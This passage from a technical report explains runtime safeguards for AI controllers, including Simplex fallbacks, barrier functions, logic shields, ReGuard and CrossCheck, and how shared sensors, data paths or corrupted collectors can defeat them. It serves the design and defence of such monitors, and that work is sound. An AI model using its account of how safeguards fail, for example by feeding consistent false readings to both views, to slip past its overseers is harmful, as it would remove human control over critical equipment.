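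With the look-ahead set to 12 periods, a neural network trained by imitating a human driver then drove the robot around an urban test track. The fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second or less, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path. The result shows that the arrangement can work on real hardware, but three runs are too few to give a good estimate of how often it would fail.

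### Barrier functions

In the load example, a line of algebra gives the recoverable set. For a system with many interacting variables, engineers often use a barrier function instead, a formula *h*(*x*) that maps the system's state to one number. The number is negative for every unsafe state and positive inside a region where the controller can keep the system. The edge of that region, where *h* is zero, is the barrier.

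Let *f*(*x*, *u*) be the rate at which the state changes when the controller applies action *u*. The barrier holds if the action always satisfies

∇*h*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *u*) + σ(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which *h* changes. The function σ increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. Well inside the barrier, σ is large, so *h* may fall quickly. As the state nears the barrier, the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at the barrier *h* may not fall at all, so a system that starts inside stays inside.

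Engineers can use a barrier function to set a Simplex trigger. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to a microgrid, a small power network that can run with or without the main grid. The microgrid had solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the solar panels' voltage, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional device that adjusts voltage in proportion to changes in power.

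Damare and colleagues first found a barrier function, *h*, that proved the fallback safe. In each 3.2-millisecond control period, the safeguard estimated what *h* would be one period later if the AI's action went ahead. It used a Taylor approximation, which extrapolates from the current value of *h* and its rates of change, and then subtracted the largest possible error. The fallback took over if the result was zero or less, or if the state might leave the range for which the error bound was valid. Most of the difficult calculation happens in advance, so the running system only has to evaluate a formula.

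The arrangement was tested on an industrial real-time power simulator, with 100 runs for each of three configurations. The neural controller brought the voltage to its target in about 30% less time than the fallback, and the trigger never fired, so the safeguard did not reduce performance in ordinary operation.

In a test of over-caution, a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage replaced the neural network. The safeguard switched at 492.1 volts on average, just below the limit of 494.4 volts. Without the safeguard, the voltage would have exceeded the limit about three control periods later, or roughly nine milliseconds. This margin is very small, but it comes from one steady kind of failure in one configuration.

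Damare and colleagues also used an attack algorithm to look for states in which the neural controller would make a dangerous choice. It searched from 100,000 starting states in each of the three configurations and found eight, six and five such states. From these states, the neural controller always broke the voltage limit when it ran alone and never did with the safeguard. They also retrained the network after these switches. The safeguard apparently had the true state throughout, so the tests show that it protects against bad decisions but don't show whether it protects against false measurements.

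The model was also unusually accurate, with voltages that differed from the simulator's by at most 0.21%, but the proof assumes that it is exact. The safeguard switched about 0.46% below the limit, so a prediction error of 0.5% would exceed the margin. A later version of the work, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, allows an approximate model if engineers can bound its error. It also covers equipment that behaves differently in different modes, such as a battery that charges and discharges. Its tests were also simulated, and the safeguard still switched only a few control periods before a violation.

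The safeguard can also use a barrier function to correct the AI's action without handing control to a fallback. At each step, it looks for an action that satisfies the inequality and is as close as possible to the AI's proposal. If the proposal already satisfies the inequality, the safeguard leaves it unchanged.

In the load example, the barrier function is *h* = 0.75 − |*x*|, and the simplest rule for a system that moves in steps is that *h* must not become negative. Suppose the deviation is 0.6 and the AI proposes +0.1. Simplex would switch to the fallback, which might apply −0.15. The barrier filter would reduce the action to +0.03, which is closer to the AI's proposal but puts the deviation exactly on the barrier at 0.75. The fallback might then be unable to correct even a tiny model error. A stricter rule could let *h* fall by at most half in each step. The filter would change the action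 to −0.045, and the deviation would rise only to 0.675.

Engineers have to prove that, at every point inside the barrier, some allowed action satisfies the inequality. This condition can fail if they draw the barrier around the safe set instead of the recoverable set. For example, with *h* = 1 − |*x*| and a deviation of 0.9, the filter could apply the smallest sufficient correction, −0.08, and let the deviation reach exactly 1. Staying there would then require −0.2, but the actuator can only supply −0.15.

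The calculation is fairly easy when the action enters the equations of motion linearly. Jäger and colleagues point out that for other systems it may not finish within the control period. They also warn of chattering near the barrier, where small fluctuations repeatedly switch the correction on and off and wear out the actuators. Finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited actuators remains an open problem.

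### Black-Box Simplex

All these methods need a proof about the fallback or the barrier before the system runs. Some of the best candidates for a fallback, such as another neural network, are too complicated for such a proof. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof with a check during operation. "Black box" means that the check uses no information about how either controller works internally.

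The safeguard always keeps a complete escape plan in memory. At each step, the AI controller proposes one command, and the fallback computes a new plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere the system can stay. A self-driving car's plan might be to carry out the AI's command, then pull over and stop. The safeguard simulates the whole plan. If every state is acceptable, the new plan replaces the old one and the AI's command runs. If the plan fails, or the simulation takes too long, the safeguard discards it and runs the next command of the old plan.

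The system always has a safe plan to follow, because it starts with one and the safeguard replaces it only with another safe plan. This holds even if both controllers are wrong at every step. It depends on the safeguard's own check never accepting an unsafe plan, which remains to be proved.

A safeguard that rejects every plan would also meet this guarantee, so Mehmood and colleagues separately prove when the safeguard avoids over-caution. The AI stays in control the whole time if each of its commands leaves some escape open, the fallback always finds an escape when one exists, and the check accepts every safe plan. A real fallback will sometimes miss an escape, and the safeguard will then block a harmless command, but the system remains safe.

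In a simulated test, neural networks controlled 15 F-16 aircraft that each had to cross to the opposite side of a circle. Without the safeguard, two aircraft collided. With it, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, and their paths resembled a roundabout.

The method shifts work from design time to run time, when the system has to simulate a plan at every step. If the outcome is uncertain, it has to calculate every state it might reach, which takes much longer. The method also needs an accurate model. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this a heavy burden, since conventional control theory needs one too, but the delivery robot's excursions of several metres suggest that it can be one in practice.

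The plan must also end in a safe state. A car can park and an aircraft can circle, but the load in the worked example has no comparable state. Its deviation starts growing again as soon as the commands stop, unless it is exactly zero. A fixed list of commands would have to end by handing over to a controller that keeps measuring and correcting, so engineers would still need a proof for that controller.

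### Shields built from logical rules

Many decisions in a network or plant are choices from a list, such as which pump to stop or which route to use. Engineers can write the requirements for these decisions as logical rules and calculate which choices keep the requirements achievable. In the narrower sense, a shield is a table of permitted actions derived from such rules.

A cooling plant might have two pumps and a rule that cooling must never stop for more than one minute. A stopped pump needs two minutes to start. If both pumps are off, the plant is still within the rule for the first minute, but it can no longer avoid breaking it.

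The calculation works backward from failure. It first marks every state that breaks the rule, then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this second step until no more states qualify. The unmarked states form the recoverable set. During operation, the shield removes any action that could lead to a marked state and lets the AI choose among the rest.

The result depends heavily on which events the model allows. If pumps never fail, the AI may stop one pump as long as the other is running. If one pump may fail at a time, the AI must keep both running, because if only one were running and it failed, the other would not be ready for two minutes. If both may fail within the same two minutes, every state is marked, and two pumps are not enough to guarantee that the rule is kept. The engineers would then have to add a pump, weaken the rule or decide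 that the double failure is unlikely enough to ignore. Allowing too many events makes the shield overcautious, but if the model leaves out events that can happen, the shield's guarantee is unreliable.

The other difficulty is the number of possible states. Twenty links that can each be up or down have just over a million combinations, and forty have more than a trillion. Engineers usually have to group similar states, and must then show that the grouping does not hide a dangerous one.

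### Searching for the controller's worst cases

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, by Hè, Jin and Apostolaki at Princeton, describes ReGuard, a system that learns logical rules from situations in which a particular AI controller performs badly. ReGuard does not retrain the controller or need a formal model of the network, but it needs a simulator or emulator to run tests.

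ReGuard looks for conditions in which the controller does much worse than it could have done. For a sequence of network conditions *e*, let *J* be the total score that a controller earns. The regret is

*R*(*e*) = *J*(best alternative, *e*) − *J*(AI controller, *e*)

Regret is high only when a better choice was available, so a network on which every method does badly gives a low regret. One part of ReGuard is trained by reinforcement learning to vary the network conditions so that the regret is as large as possible. To calculate the regret, ReGuard compares two of the three controllers tested with the best of several simple established algorithms running under the same conditions. It compares the third with the best sequence of choices over a short period, found by trying every sequence.

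The three controllers were Sage, which decides how fast a computer sends data; Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers. For Sage, the average gap was 64% in the conditions ReGuard found, while random testing found a gap of 41%. For Pensieve, ReGuard's average gap was about seven times the one from random testing. For Park, ReGuard's average gap was 43%.

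Hè and colleagues prove that the regret they find is within ε + δ of the worst possible under the range of conditions the operator specifies. Here ε is how far the search falls short of the best search, and δ is how far the chosen alternative falls short of the best policy. The theorem doesn't show that either number is small, but the gap in each example is real, because another method performed better by that amount under the same conditions.

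Park is an example of such a failure. On ordinary workloads, it sent 5.6% of jobs to one slow server. When small jobs dominated, it sent 76.3% there, although at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time. ReGuard compares the controller's decisions with those of the better algorithm and turns recurring differences into rules. For Park, one rule applies when a small job arrives while the slow server is busy and the fastest one would still be lightly loaded. Another makes the fastest server available again. For Sage, the rules raise or lower the sending rate by a small step. If no rule applies, the controller's choice goes through unchanged.

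The rules removed 79 to 85% of the gap in the hardest conditions and slightly improved performance in ordinary ones. Retraining on the difficult cases often worsened performance in ordinary conditions. Hè and colleagues then searched again for weaknesses in the protected controller and relearned the rules from all the examples. After three rounds, the largest gaps the search could find for Sage averaged 3.8%. The same kind of search produced both the rules and this test, so a weakness it tends to miss could have survived every round.

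Sage used about half of the ten milliseconds available for each decision with the rules running, compared with 41% without them. It was still fast enough to adjust traffic continuously.

ReGuard protects performance, however, and has no safe set. The proof covers only the search for bad cases, not whether a corrected action is safe. If a rule raises Sage's sending rate on a nearly overloaded link, ReGuard does not guarantee that the link can carry the extra traffic. Engineers who need a hard limit would still have to check the corrected action against it, as they would any other proposal from the AI.

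## Getting a view of the system that does not depend on the AI

A limit protects the equipment only if the safeguard has an accurate estimate of the system's state. In the earlier load example, the safeguard takes over at a deviation of 0.54. Suppose the true deviation is 0.7, but a faulty meter shows 0.4. The AI controller stays in charge, and if it adds 0.1, the deviation reaches 0.94. The fallback can recover only from 0.75 or less, so the load will leave the safe set even though the safeguard followed its rules.

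A second meter would reveal the error, but only if the fault in the first meter did not also affect the second.

### What has to be separate

An AI controller and its safeguard can share much more than a sensor. The table lists six things they may share and, for each, a fault that would mislead both.

| Shared part | Fault | How things look in both views |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A power meter in an amplifier reads 3 dB low | The channels look weak, so raising the gain looks right |
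| Data path | A collector freezes and keeps sending its last readings | The network looks healthy after a cable cut |
| Clock | A device's clock runs ten minutes fast | Readings that are ten minutes old look current |
| Software | After an upgrade, a device leaves its error count blank, and a shared program reads the blank as zero | A failing link looks perfect |
| Model of the system | The records place two hospital links in separate ducts, but both run through the same one | Each link looks like a backup for the other |
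| Team | An engineer mutes the alarms in both systems during maintenance and forgets to turn them back on | A fault looks like normal silence |

A second sensor helps only with the first of these faults. The shared duct is probably the hardest to find, because both links work normally until someone digs through them, and no measurement of traffic or power would show the mistake in the records.

Readings often travel over the network they describe, a dependency that is easy to overlook. When Facebook's backbone went down in 2021, the engineers' internal tools failed with it. A second collector that depended on the same backbone would have stopped reporting too, so some operators build a separate network for managing their equipment.

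Two different programs can still share a weakness if they learned from similar data. In a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use conventional software for the guards around a learned sensor, partly because engineers may be unable to verify a learned guard. They warn that a sensor and a guard can fail together if they use the same input stream. They also doubt that a confidence score computed inside the model is different enough from the model's answer to serve as a monitor on its own.

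### Two collectors in a network

Ciena's fuller design gives each view its own data collector. Suppose an attacker feeds the primary collector false readings that show congestion on link A, which is really half empty. The AI uses these readings and diagnoses congestion. A second diagnosis, which applies engineering rules to the secondary collector's data, finds nothing wrong. The first checkpoint then discards the AI's diagnosis.

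If the attacker corrupts the secondary collector instead, the checkpoint may discard a correct diagnosis from the AI. This can delay a repair but does not send a harmful command to the network. To get one through, the attacker would have to corrupt both collectors in matching ways. Ong and colleagues present several collectors and data sources as a defence against this kind of attack.

In that design, however, both collectors communicate with the same equipment. If a router sends a false value because its counter is broken or the attacker controls the router, both collectors receive that value.

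The independent view is also optional, so an operator cannot assume that every safeguard of this kind has one. In the simpler version of the design, a single collection engine stores the telemetry for the AI, and the safeguard can work from the uncertainties that the AI reports about its own answers. The patent also allows a safeguard that uses the same network information as the AI.

A safeguard may also see more of the network than the AI does. Many networks consist of domains, such as regions or technical layers, and an AI controller may run only one of them. Suppose an AI routes data over two links between a pair of cities and proposes shutting one down to save power. In the optical domain, which the AI doesn't see, engineers are about to disconnect the fibre that carries the other link. A safeguard that sees both domains can stop the shutdown. Ong and colleagues also let the safeguard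 exchange information with another network's safeguard.

A safeguard can see more of the system than the AI does and still lack an independent view. If it gets its data about the AI's own domain from the AI's collector, any errors in that data will affect both.

### Sources for a second view of a network

A network offers several ways to check what is happening, and they have different blind spots.

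| Source | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Device counters | Traffic, errors and discarded packets at each port | Short bursts, and faults in the device that does the counting |
| Routing messages | Which links and destinations the routers treat as reachable | Overload, and links that pass small routing messages but lose other data |
| Test traffic | Delay and loss along a path | Rare losses, and paths that the test packets do not take |
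| State held by the execution layer | The settings it has sent to the equipment | Commands that failed, and changes someone made by hand |

Counters take little effort to collect because the equipment already keeps them, but operators often read them as averages, which can hide short bursts. If a link is full for 15 seconds and empty for the rest of a five-minute period, its average load is 5%, although it may have dropped packets during the burst. Operators can also check counters against one another. The number of bytes that one router sends into a fibre should match the number the router at the other end receives. Two separate devices do the counting, so a mismatch points to lost data or a broken counter.

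Test traffic does not depend on a device's report about itself, but it samples only a small part of what the network carries. If a path loses one packet in a thousand, a batch of 100 test packets will arrive complete about 90% of the time. Routers also spread traffic over parallel links, so the test packets may miss a bad link that carries some customers' data.

The execution layer's records are a weak check on whether an action worked. If an amplifier fails to carry out a command to raise its gain by 1 dB, the records may still show the new setting. The amplifier's output power, measured at the next site along the fibre, would show that the gain had not changed.

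Some faults appear in only one source. For example, a router with damaged memory may drop packets for a few destinations while its ports stay up and its routing messages look normal. If it does not count the packets it drops, its counters look normal too, and the execution layer still has the correct settings on record. Test packets sent to those destinations would reveal the fault, but the safeguard would still have to decide which source to believe.

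### How often both views fail together

If two views each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million cases. If even a small proportion of their failures have a shared cause, failing together becomes much more likely.

Let *p* be the probability that one view fails, and let *β* be the fraction of its failures with a cause that affects both views. A simple estimate of the probability that both fail is

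*βp* + (1 − *β*)²*p*²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* at one in 1,000, the results are as follows.

| Failures with a shared cause | Both views fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 cases |
| 0.1% | 500,000 cases |
| 1% | 91,000 cases |
| 5% | 20,000 cases |
| 20% | 5,000 cases |

For a controller that makes one decision a minute, two independent views of the system would both fail on the same decision about once every two years. If 5% of failures came from causes that affect both views, this would happen about 27 times a year. The 5% is only an illustration, and the real figure depends on what the two views have in common.

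At 5%, shared causes account for about 98% of the joint failures. Halving the rate of separate failures or adding a third view with the same weakness would therefore make almost no difference. Engineers would gain much more by removing a shared cause, such as a common power supply or calibration procedure.

Bloomfield and colleagues give a similar example with five sensors that each detect 90% of objects. If the sensors fail independently, a majority vote detects 99.1%. But if a fifth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects all five, the majority detects only about 97.5%, so it misses nearly three times as many objects.

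Comparing views can reveal errors even when all the views fail at once, as long as they fail differently. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that rain may degrade every sensor, but the errors are likely to differ. An object missing from the training data is more dangerous, because all the sensors may consistently fail to detect it, and a comparison would then show agreement.

### Separation in process plants

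IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires engineers to keep the ordinary control system separate enough that its failures cannot compromise the safety system, unless they also build the control system to the safety standard.

The standard is particularly strict about devices whose failure could both cause a dangerous situation and disable the protection against it. For example, if a tank's level sensor sticks at half full, the control system keeps pumping. An emergency shut-off that relies on the same sensor won't stop the tank from overflowing. Engineers may use such a device for both control and protection only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

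Under the standard, they should also look for common causes of failure across the plant's layers of protection. Two level sensors of the same make can clog with the same deposit, so a float and a radar gauge may work better than two floats. The same analysis would be useful for an AI controller and its safeguard, especially where both use telemetry from one supplier's equipment.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

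On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control function called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. It activated when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large, and it took this angle from a single sensor. MCAS was conventional software, but an AI controller with the same input could fail in the same way.

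KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, traces the error to a replacement sensor fitted on the left side the day before. Its reading was off by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not reveal this. A sensor on the right provided a second view, but MCAS didn't use it. The flight recorder shows that the two sensors' readings differed by about 21 degrees from the take-off run until the recording ends.

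The aircraft also had software to give an alert when the sensors disagreed. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, explains that the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display. Lion Air's aircraft did not have a working alert.

The pilots were the remaining protection against MCAS, but the faulty sensor also affected their warnings and instruments. It set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, and it distorted his airspeed and altitude readings. At one point his display showed an altitude of 340 feet while the first officer's showed 570. The sensor caused all of these problems, though they looked unrelated.

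The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude. The controller answered 900 feet, while the two cockpit displays showed 790 and 1,040. Air traffic displays normally use an altitude that the aircraft transmits, so the controller's figure was probably not an independent measurement either.

World of Aviation quotes the Indonesian investigators, KNKT, as concluding that MCAS's reliance on one sensor "met all certification requirements". The safety assessment was based on incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond. KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate.

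Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The FAA describes a redesign in which the software compares the readings from both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Boeing chose this threshold to allow for sensor tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. The error in the Lion Air sensor was nearly four times this threshold.

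The old electronics could detect a broken circuit, but not a bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor. The FAA calls readings from such sensors "valid erroneous" data, because the electronics label them as valid although they are wrong. Comparing two sensors catches this error when it affects only one of them. If a repair shop miscalibrated both in the same way, both would show the same wrong angle. The sensor's repair manual now requires a final independent check, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before returning it to service.

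Boeing also added a monitor that compares the commands from the aircraft's two flight control computers. The standby computer uses the same data as the active one for this comparison, so a difference between their commands indicates a computing fault rather than different inputs. For the same reason, the monitor cannot detect false data, which the sensor comparison is meant to detect.

MCAS can still depend on a single sensor, because if the electronics detect that one has failed, it continues to use the other. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and the new software would limit any resulting push to a single command. That limit would help even if the two failures were not independent.

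### Views that correct one another

Independent estimates can also become dependent while the system is running. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a safeguard that Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, designed for taxiing aircraft. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance. One uses GPS velocity, one detects the line in images, and one uses the aircraft's acceleration.

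In a demonstration, the engineers trained the network only on morning images and then tested it at four in the afternoon. The monitors were able to intervene to keep the aircraft safe because their algorithms did not depend on the network's training. A dirty camera would be a harder test if the line-detecting monitor used the same images as the network.

The GPS and acceleration monitors calculate position by adding up small changes, so their errors accumulate. To correct this, the design resets the GPS position using the image-based estimate and starts the acceleration monitor from the best estimate that the other two provide. Suppose the image software mistakes the edge line for the centre line. The GPS estimate would expose the mistake before the reset, but afterwards it contains the same error. Any acceleration estimate that starts from it does too, so all three monitors give the same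 wrong position.

Engineers can reduce this danger by limiting how far one reset may move an estimate. They can also go without resetting one of the estimates for as long as its drift allows.

### Letting the safeguard use the AI's output

A fully separate safeguard may be overcautious because it has less information than the AI. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this caution by letting a self-driving car's safeguard use some of the AI's results.

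They start from a design with two obstacle detectors. One is part of a learned driving system, and the other is a conventional program that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The program is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the AI misses an obstacle that the program classifies as dangerous, the safeguard stops the car.

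This program does not know where the lanes are, so it may also brake for a car parked in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues therefore give it the AI's estimate of the lane boundaries. The safeguard still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane.

They tested this in a driving simulator, running each system ten times in each situation. The AI failed to detect the obstacle in both situations.

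| System | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Separate safeguard | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safeguard with the AI's lane estimate | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane estimate removed most of the unnecessary stops without causing a collision. But Bansal and colleagues assumed that the lane estimates were correct and the sensors worked, so the tests measured the benefit of sharing but not the harm it could cause if either assumption were false.

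They examine the cost mathematically. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault makes the car's behaviour unsafe, and *f*₂ the same probability for an obstacle-detection fault when there is no safeguard. Let *f*₃ be the probability that a lane fault also corrupts the safeguard. If the AI gets both the lanes and the obstacles wrong, the probability of unsafe behaviour is:

| System | Formula | With *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9, *f*₃ = 0.5 |
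|---|---|---|
| AI alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 92% |
| Separate safeguard | *f*₁ | 20% |
| Safeguard with the AI's lane estimate | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 56% |

The numbers in the last column are invented, but they show how much can depend on *f*₃. In this example, the added risk, which Bansal and colleagues describe as marginal, nearly triples the probability of unsafe behaviour. If every lane fault corrupted the safeguard, unsafe behaviour would be as likely as with no safeguard.

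The proof covers a narrower case. If lane detection works, the safeguard can share it with the AI and keep the original guarantee against missed obstacles. The proof does not cover a safeguard that uses anything that feeds the AI's obstacle detector, such as a program that cleans the lidar data, because one fault there could make both detectors miss an obstacle.

The remaining weakness is that two functions count as independent if neither feeds the other, even when both use the same inputs. In the simulator, a single learned model produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun or an unfamiliar road could plausibly make both wrong at once. They might then fail together much more often than their separate failure rates suggest, and the safeguard would lose its protective effect in those cases.

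Sharing would be safer if the AI's information could only make the safeguard stricter, for example by adding an obstacle the lidar program missed. But the improvement in the simulator came from information that made the safeguard more lenient. Engineers who want the same benefit with less risk could take the lane boundaries from a surveyed map and a separate positioning system, as long as someone keeps the map up to date.

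The safeguard can also send information to the AI. When it rejects an action, it can identify the obstacle that was in the way and let the AI plan again. The safeguard then checks the new plan against the same constraints and brakes if the plan fails. Bansal and colleagues tested this separately, in a second simulator with a different driving system, and the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. Sharing this information doesn't weaken the safeguard's view, because none of its estimates come from the AI.

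## Deciding what to believe when measurements disagree

A second view of the system can show that something is wrong, but the safeguard still has to work out which view to use. The byte counters at the two ends of a link, which should match, make a simple example. Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs*, describe a case in which router A counts 74 units leaving for router B, but B counts only 5 arriving. (A WAN, or wide-area network, connects distant sites.)

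When these two readings disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The redesigned 737 MAX has the same problem, so its software turns off MCAS when the two sensors disagree.

A third reading can settle the matter. Apart from any data it drops, a router sends out as much as it takes in. B also receives 23 units from outside the network, sends 75 units out of the network and returns 24 to A. If *x* is the traffic arriving from A, then

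*x* + 23 = 75 + 24

so *x* is 76. This is close to A's count of 74, which means that B's count of 5 is probably the wrong one.

With three readings of the same quantity, a majority vote can reject one wrong reading, but if two are wrong in the same way, the vote rejects the correct one. In general, it takes 2*q* + 1 readings to be sure of rejecting *q* wrong ones.

### Fitting one state to all the measurements

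Power grids have thousands of meters, but rarely three on the same wire. The meters measure different quantities, such as voltages and power flows, and the laws of electricity connect these quantities. State estimation uses the connections to find the state of the grid that best fits all the readings.

*JuliaGrid* (Cosovic, Kundacina and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps for estimating the state of a power grid. The software first uses the positions of the circuit breakers to work out which equipment is connected. It then checks whether the measurements are sufficient to determine the state. If they aren't, the operator has to fill the gaps with substitutes such as load forecasts. The software then calculates the state and, finally, looks for bad readings.

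The usual method chooses the state *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ [(*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*)) / σᵢ]²

Here *z*ᵢ is the reading of meter *i*, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is what the meter should show in state *x*, and σᵢ is its typical error. The residual is the difference between a reading and its fitted value. The normalized residual is the residual divided by the spread it would have if all the meters were working normally. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) uses the common rule of suspecting the reading with the largest normalized residual if that normalized residual exceeds 3.

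Suppose a transformer feeds two lines, and line 1 has a meter at each end. The true flows are 60 and 40 megawatts, each meter has a typical error of 2 megawatts, and losses are negligible. The meter at the far end of line 1 is broken and shows 90 megawatts.

| Meter | Reading | Fitted value | Residual | Normalized residual (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1, near end | 60 | 72 | −12 | 7.7 |
| Line 1, far end | 90 | 72 | 18 | 11.6 |
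| Line 2 | 40 | 34 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Transformer total | 100 | 106 | −6 | 4.7 |

All four readings have residuals above the threshold, although three of the readings are correct, because the broken meter has pulled the fitted values away from the true ones. The software should remove only the worst reading and fit the state again. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes this loop, which repeats until no residual is above the threshold. Here, one removal is enough, because the other three readings agree exactly on flows of 60 and 40.

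If line 1 had only the broken meter, the remaining readings would be 90, 40 and 100, and all three normalized residuals would be 8.7. The test would still detect an error but could no longer show which reading was wrong, just as with the two router counters.

A threshold of 3 also flags some good readings. If errors follow the normal distribution, a good reading exceeds it about once in 370 cases, so a grid with 10,000 measurements would have about 27 good readings flagged in every run. Many programs therefore start with a chi-squared test, which checks whether the sum of the squared residuals is larger than ordinary errors would explain, and search for bad readings only if it is.

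The equations can be wrong too. *pandapower* (2017), which presents an open-source grid analysis program, notes that the chi-squared test can also fail because the assumed network layout does not fit the data. If the records show an open breaker as closed, removing the worst readings one by one would discard good measurements and leave the layout error uncorrected.

### Wrong inputs to a network controller

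Google's wide-area network has a central controller that chooses routes for traffic. The controller needs a map of the network with the capacity of each link, and the demand, which is the rate of traffic from each entry point to each exit. It is conventional software, but an AI controller would need much the same inputs.

*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer et al., 2026) reviewed all major outages from 2019 to 2024 on a large cloud provider's network (Google's, according to the conference slides). Wrong inputs caused more than a third of the outages, more than any other root cause.

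In one outage, an update introduced a bug that let a program draw part of the map before all the routers had reported. The final map lacked about a third of the available capacity. The controller chose the best routes for that map, but much of the traffic did not fit, which caused throttling and congestion. The controller checked its inputs only for obvious faults, such as an empty map or an empty region.

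These checks catch impossible inputs, but most of the inputs that caused the outages were possible and just not true at the time. Stricter limits could also reject a correct map that looks unusual, for example after a disaster has disabled many routers.

CrossCheck instead compares the inputs with the routers' own measurements. For each link, it gathers five estimates of the load. Two come from the counters at either end, and two come from balancing the traffic at each of the two routers, as in the example with A and B. The fifth is the load the link should carry if the controller's demand figures are correct.

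The system groups estimates within 5% of one another and picks the group with the most weight. It first settles the value of the link with the strongest agreement, then uses that value in the votes on the other links. This helps when several neighbouring routers have the same bug, because reliable values from elsewhere can gradually correct their measurements.

Krentsel and colleagues give the demand figures a vote, even though these are the figures being checked, because they do not depend on the router counters. In a simulation of a European research network with 30% of the counters wrong, CrossCheck raised false alarms in over 90% of cases without the voting procedure and in under 2% with it. The vote from the demand figures made the largest difference.

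After settling the loads, CrossCheck has to distinguish a bad input from leftover measurement errors. A broken counter causes mismatches around one router, but wrong demand figures cause them along every path the traffic takes. CrossCheck counts the links where the demand figures match the settled load to within about 5.6%, and reports the demand as wrong if fewer than 71.4% of links match. Both limits come from two weeks of normal operation.

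These limits are loose because correct measurements do not match exactly. Packets take time to travel, clocks differ slightly, and routes change while the system collects data. In normal operation, the load implied by demand differed from the counters by more than 15% on one link in twenty.

For the map, CrossCheck takes a majority of five votes on whether each link is working. Each end of the link supplies two votes, one based on whether its hardware detects a signal and the other on whether it is exchanging test messages with the other end. The fifth vote depends on whether the link is carrying traffic.

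Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck for four weeks on live data, without letting it affect the controller. It raised no false alarms and caught the one known wrong input, which came from a bug that doubled every demand figure in a copy of the database. Staff took most of three days to find the bug by hand. The copy fed only some planning systems, so the bug caused no outage.

This is encouraging, but a doubling of all demand is an easy error to catch, and one case is weak evidence of the detection rate. Four weeks without a false alarm is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one every nine days. Simulations with production data covered a wider range of errors.

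| Simulated error | Result |
|---|---|
| 2–3% of total demand missing | Detected in 74% of cases |
| 5% or more of total demand missing | Detected in every case |
| Up to 30% of counters reading zero | No false alarms |
| Up to 4% of routers not reporting their forwarding tables | No false alarms |

Much smaller errors can still matter. A hospital's traffic is far less than 2% of the total on a large network, so its demand could be missing altogether without setting off an alarm. CrossCheck protects the network as a whole, so critical connections need their own checks.

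The check takes about ten seconds, which is fast enough for a controller that updates its routes every few minutes. However, most of the simulated errors were random, and random errors are seldom consistent with one another, while errors introduced by an attacker might be.

### How many corrupt measurements are too many

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, asks how many measurements can be wrong, in any way at all, before a safeguard loses its guarantee. In his example, an AI controller balances the load between cells in a mobile network. Many of the measurements come from customers' phones, which the operator does not control.

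Suppose up to *q* measurement channels may be corrupt, and nobody knows which. Any state that fits all but *q* of the channels could then explain the data. Two different states may both fit this well, each treating a different set of *q* channels as corrupt. The safeguard can use only the channels outside both sets to tell which state is true, so it must be able to work out what it needs after losing any 2*q* channels.

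The voting rule is a special case. When one of three counters on a link may be wrong, removing any two still leaves one, but with only two counters, removing two leaves none.

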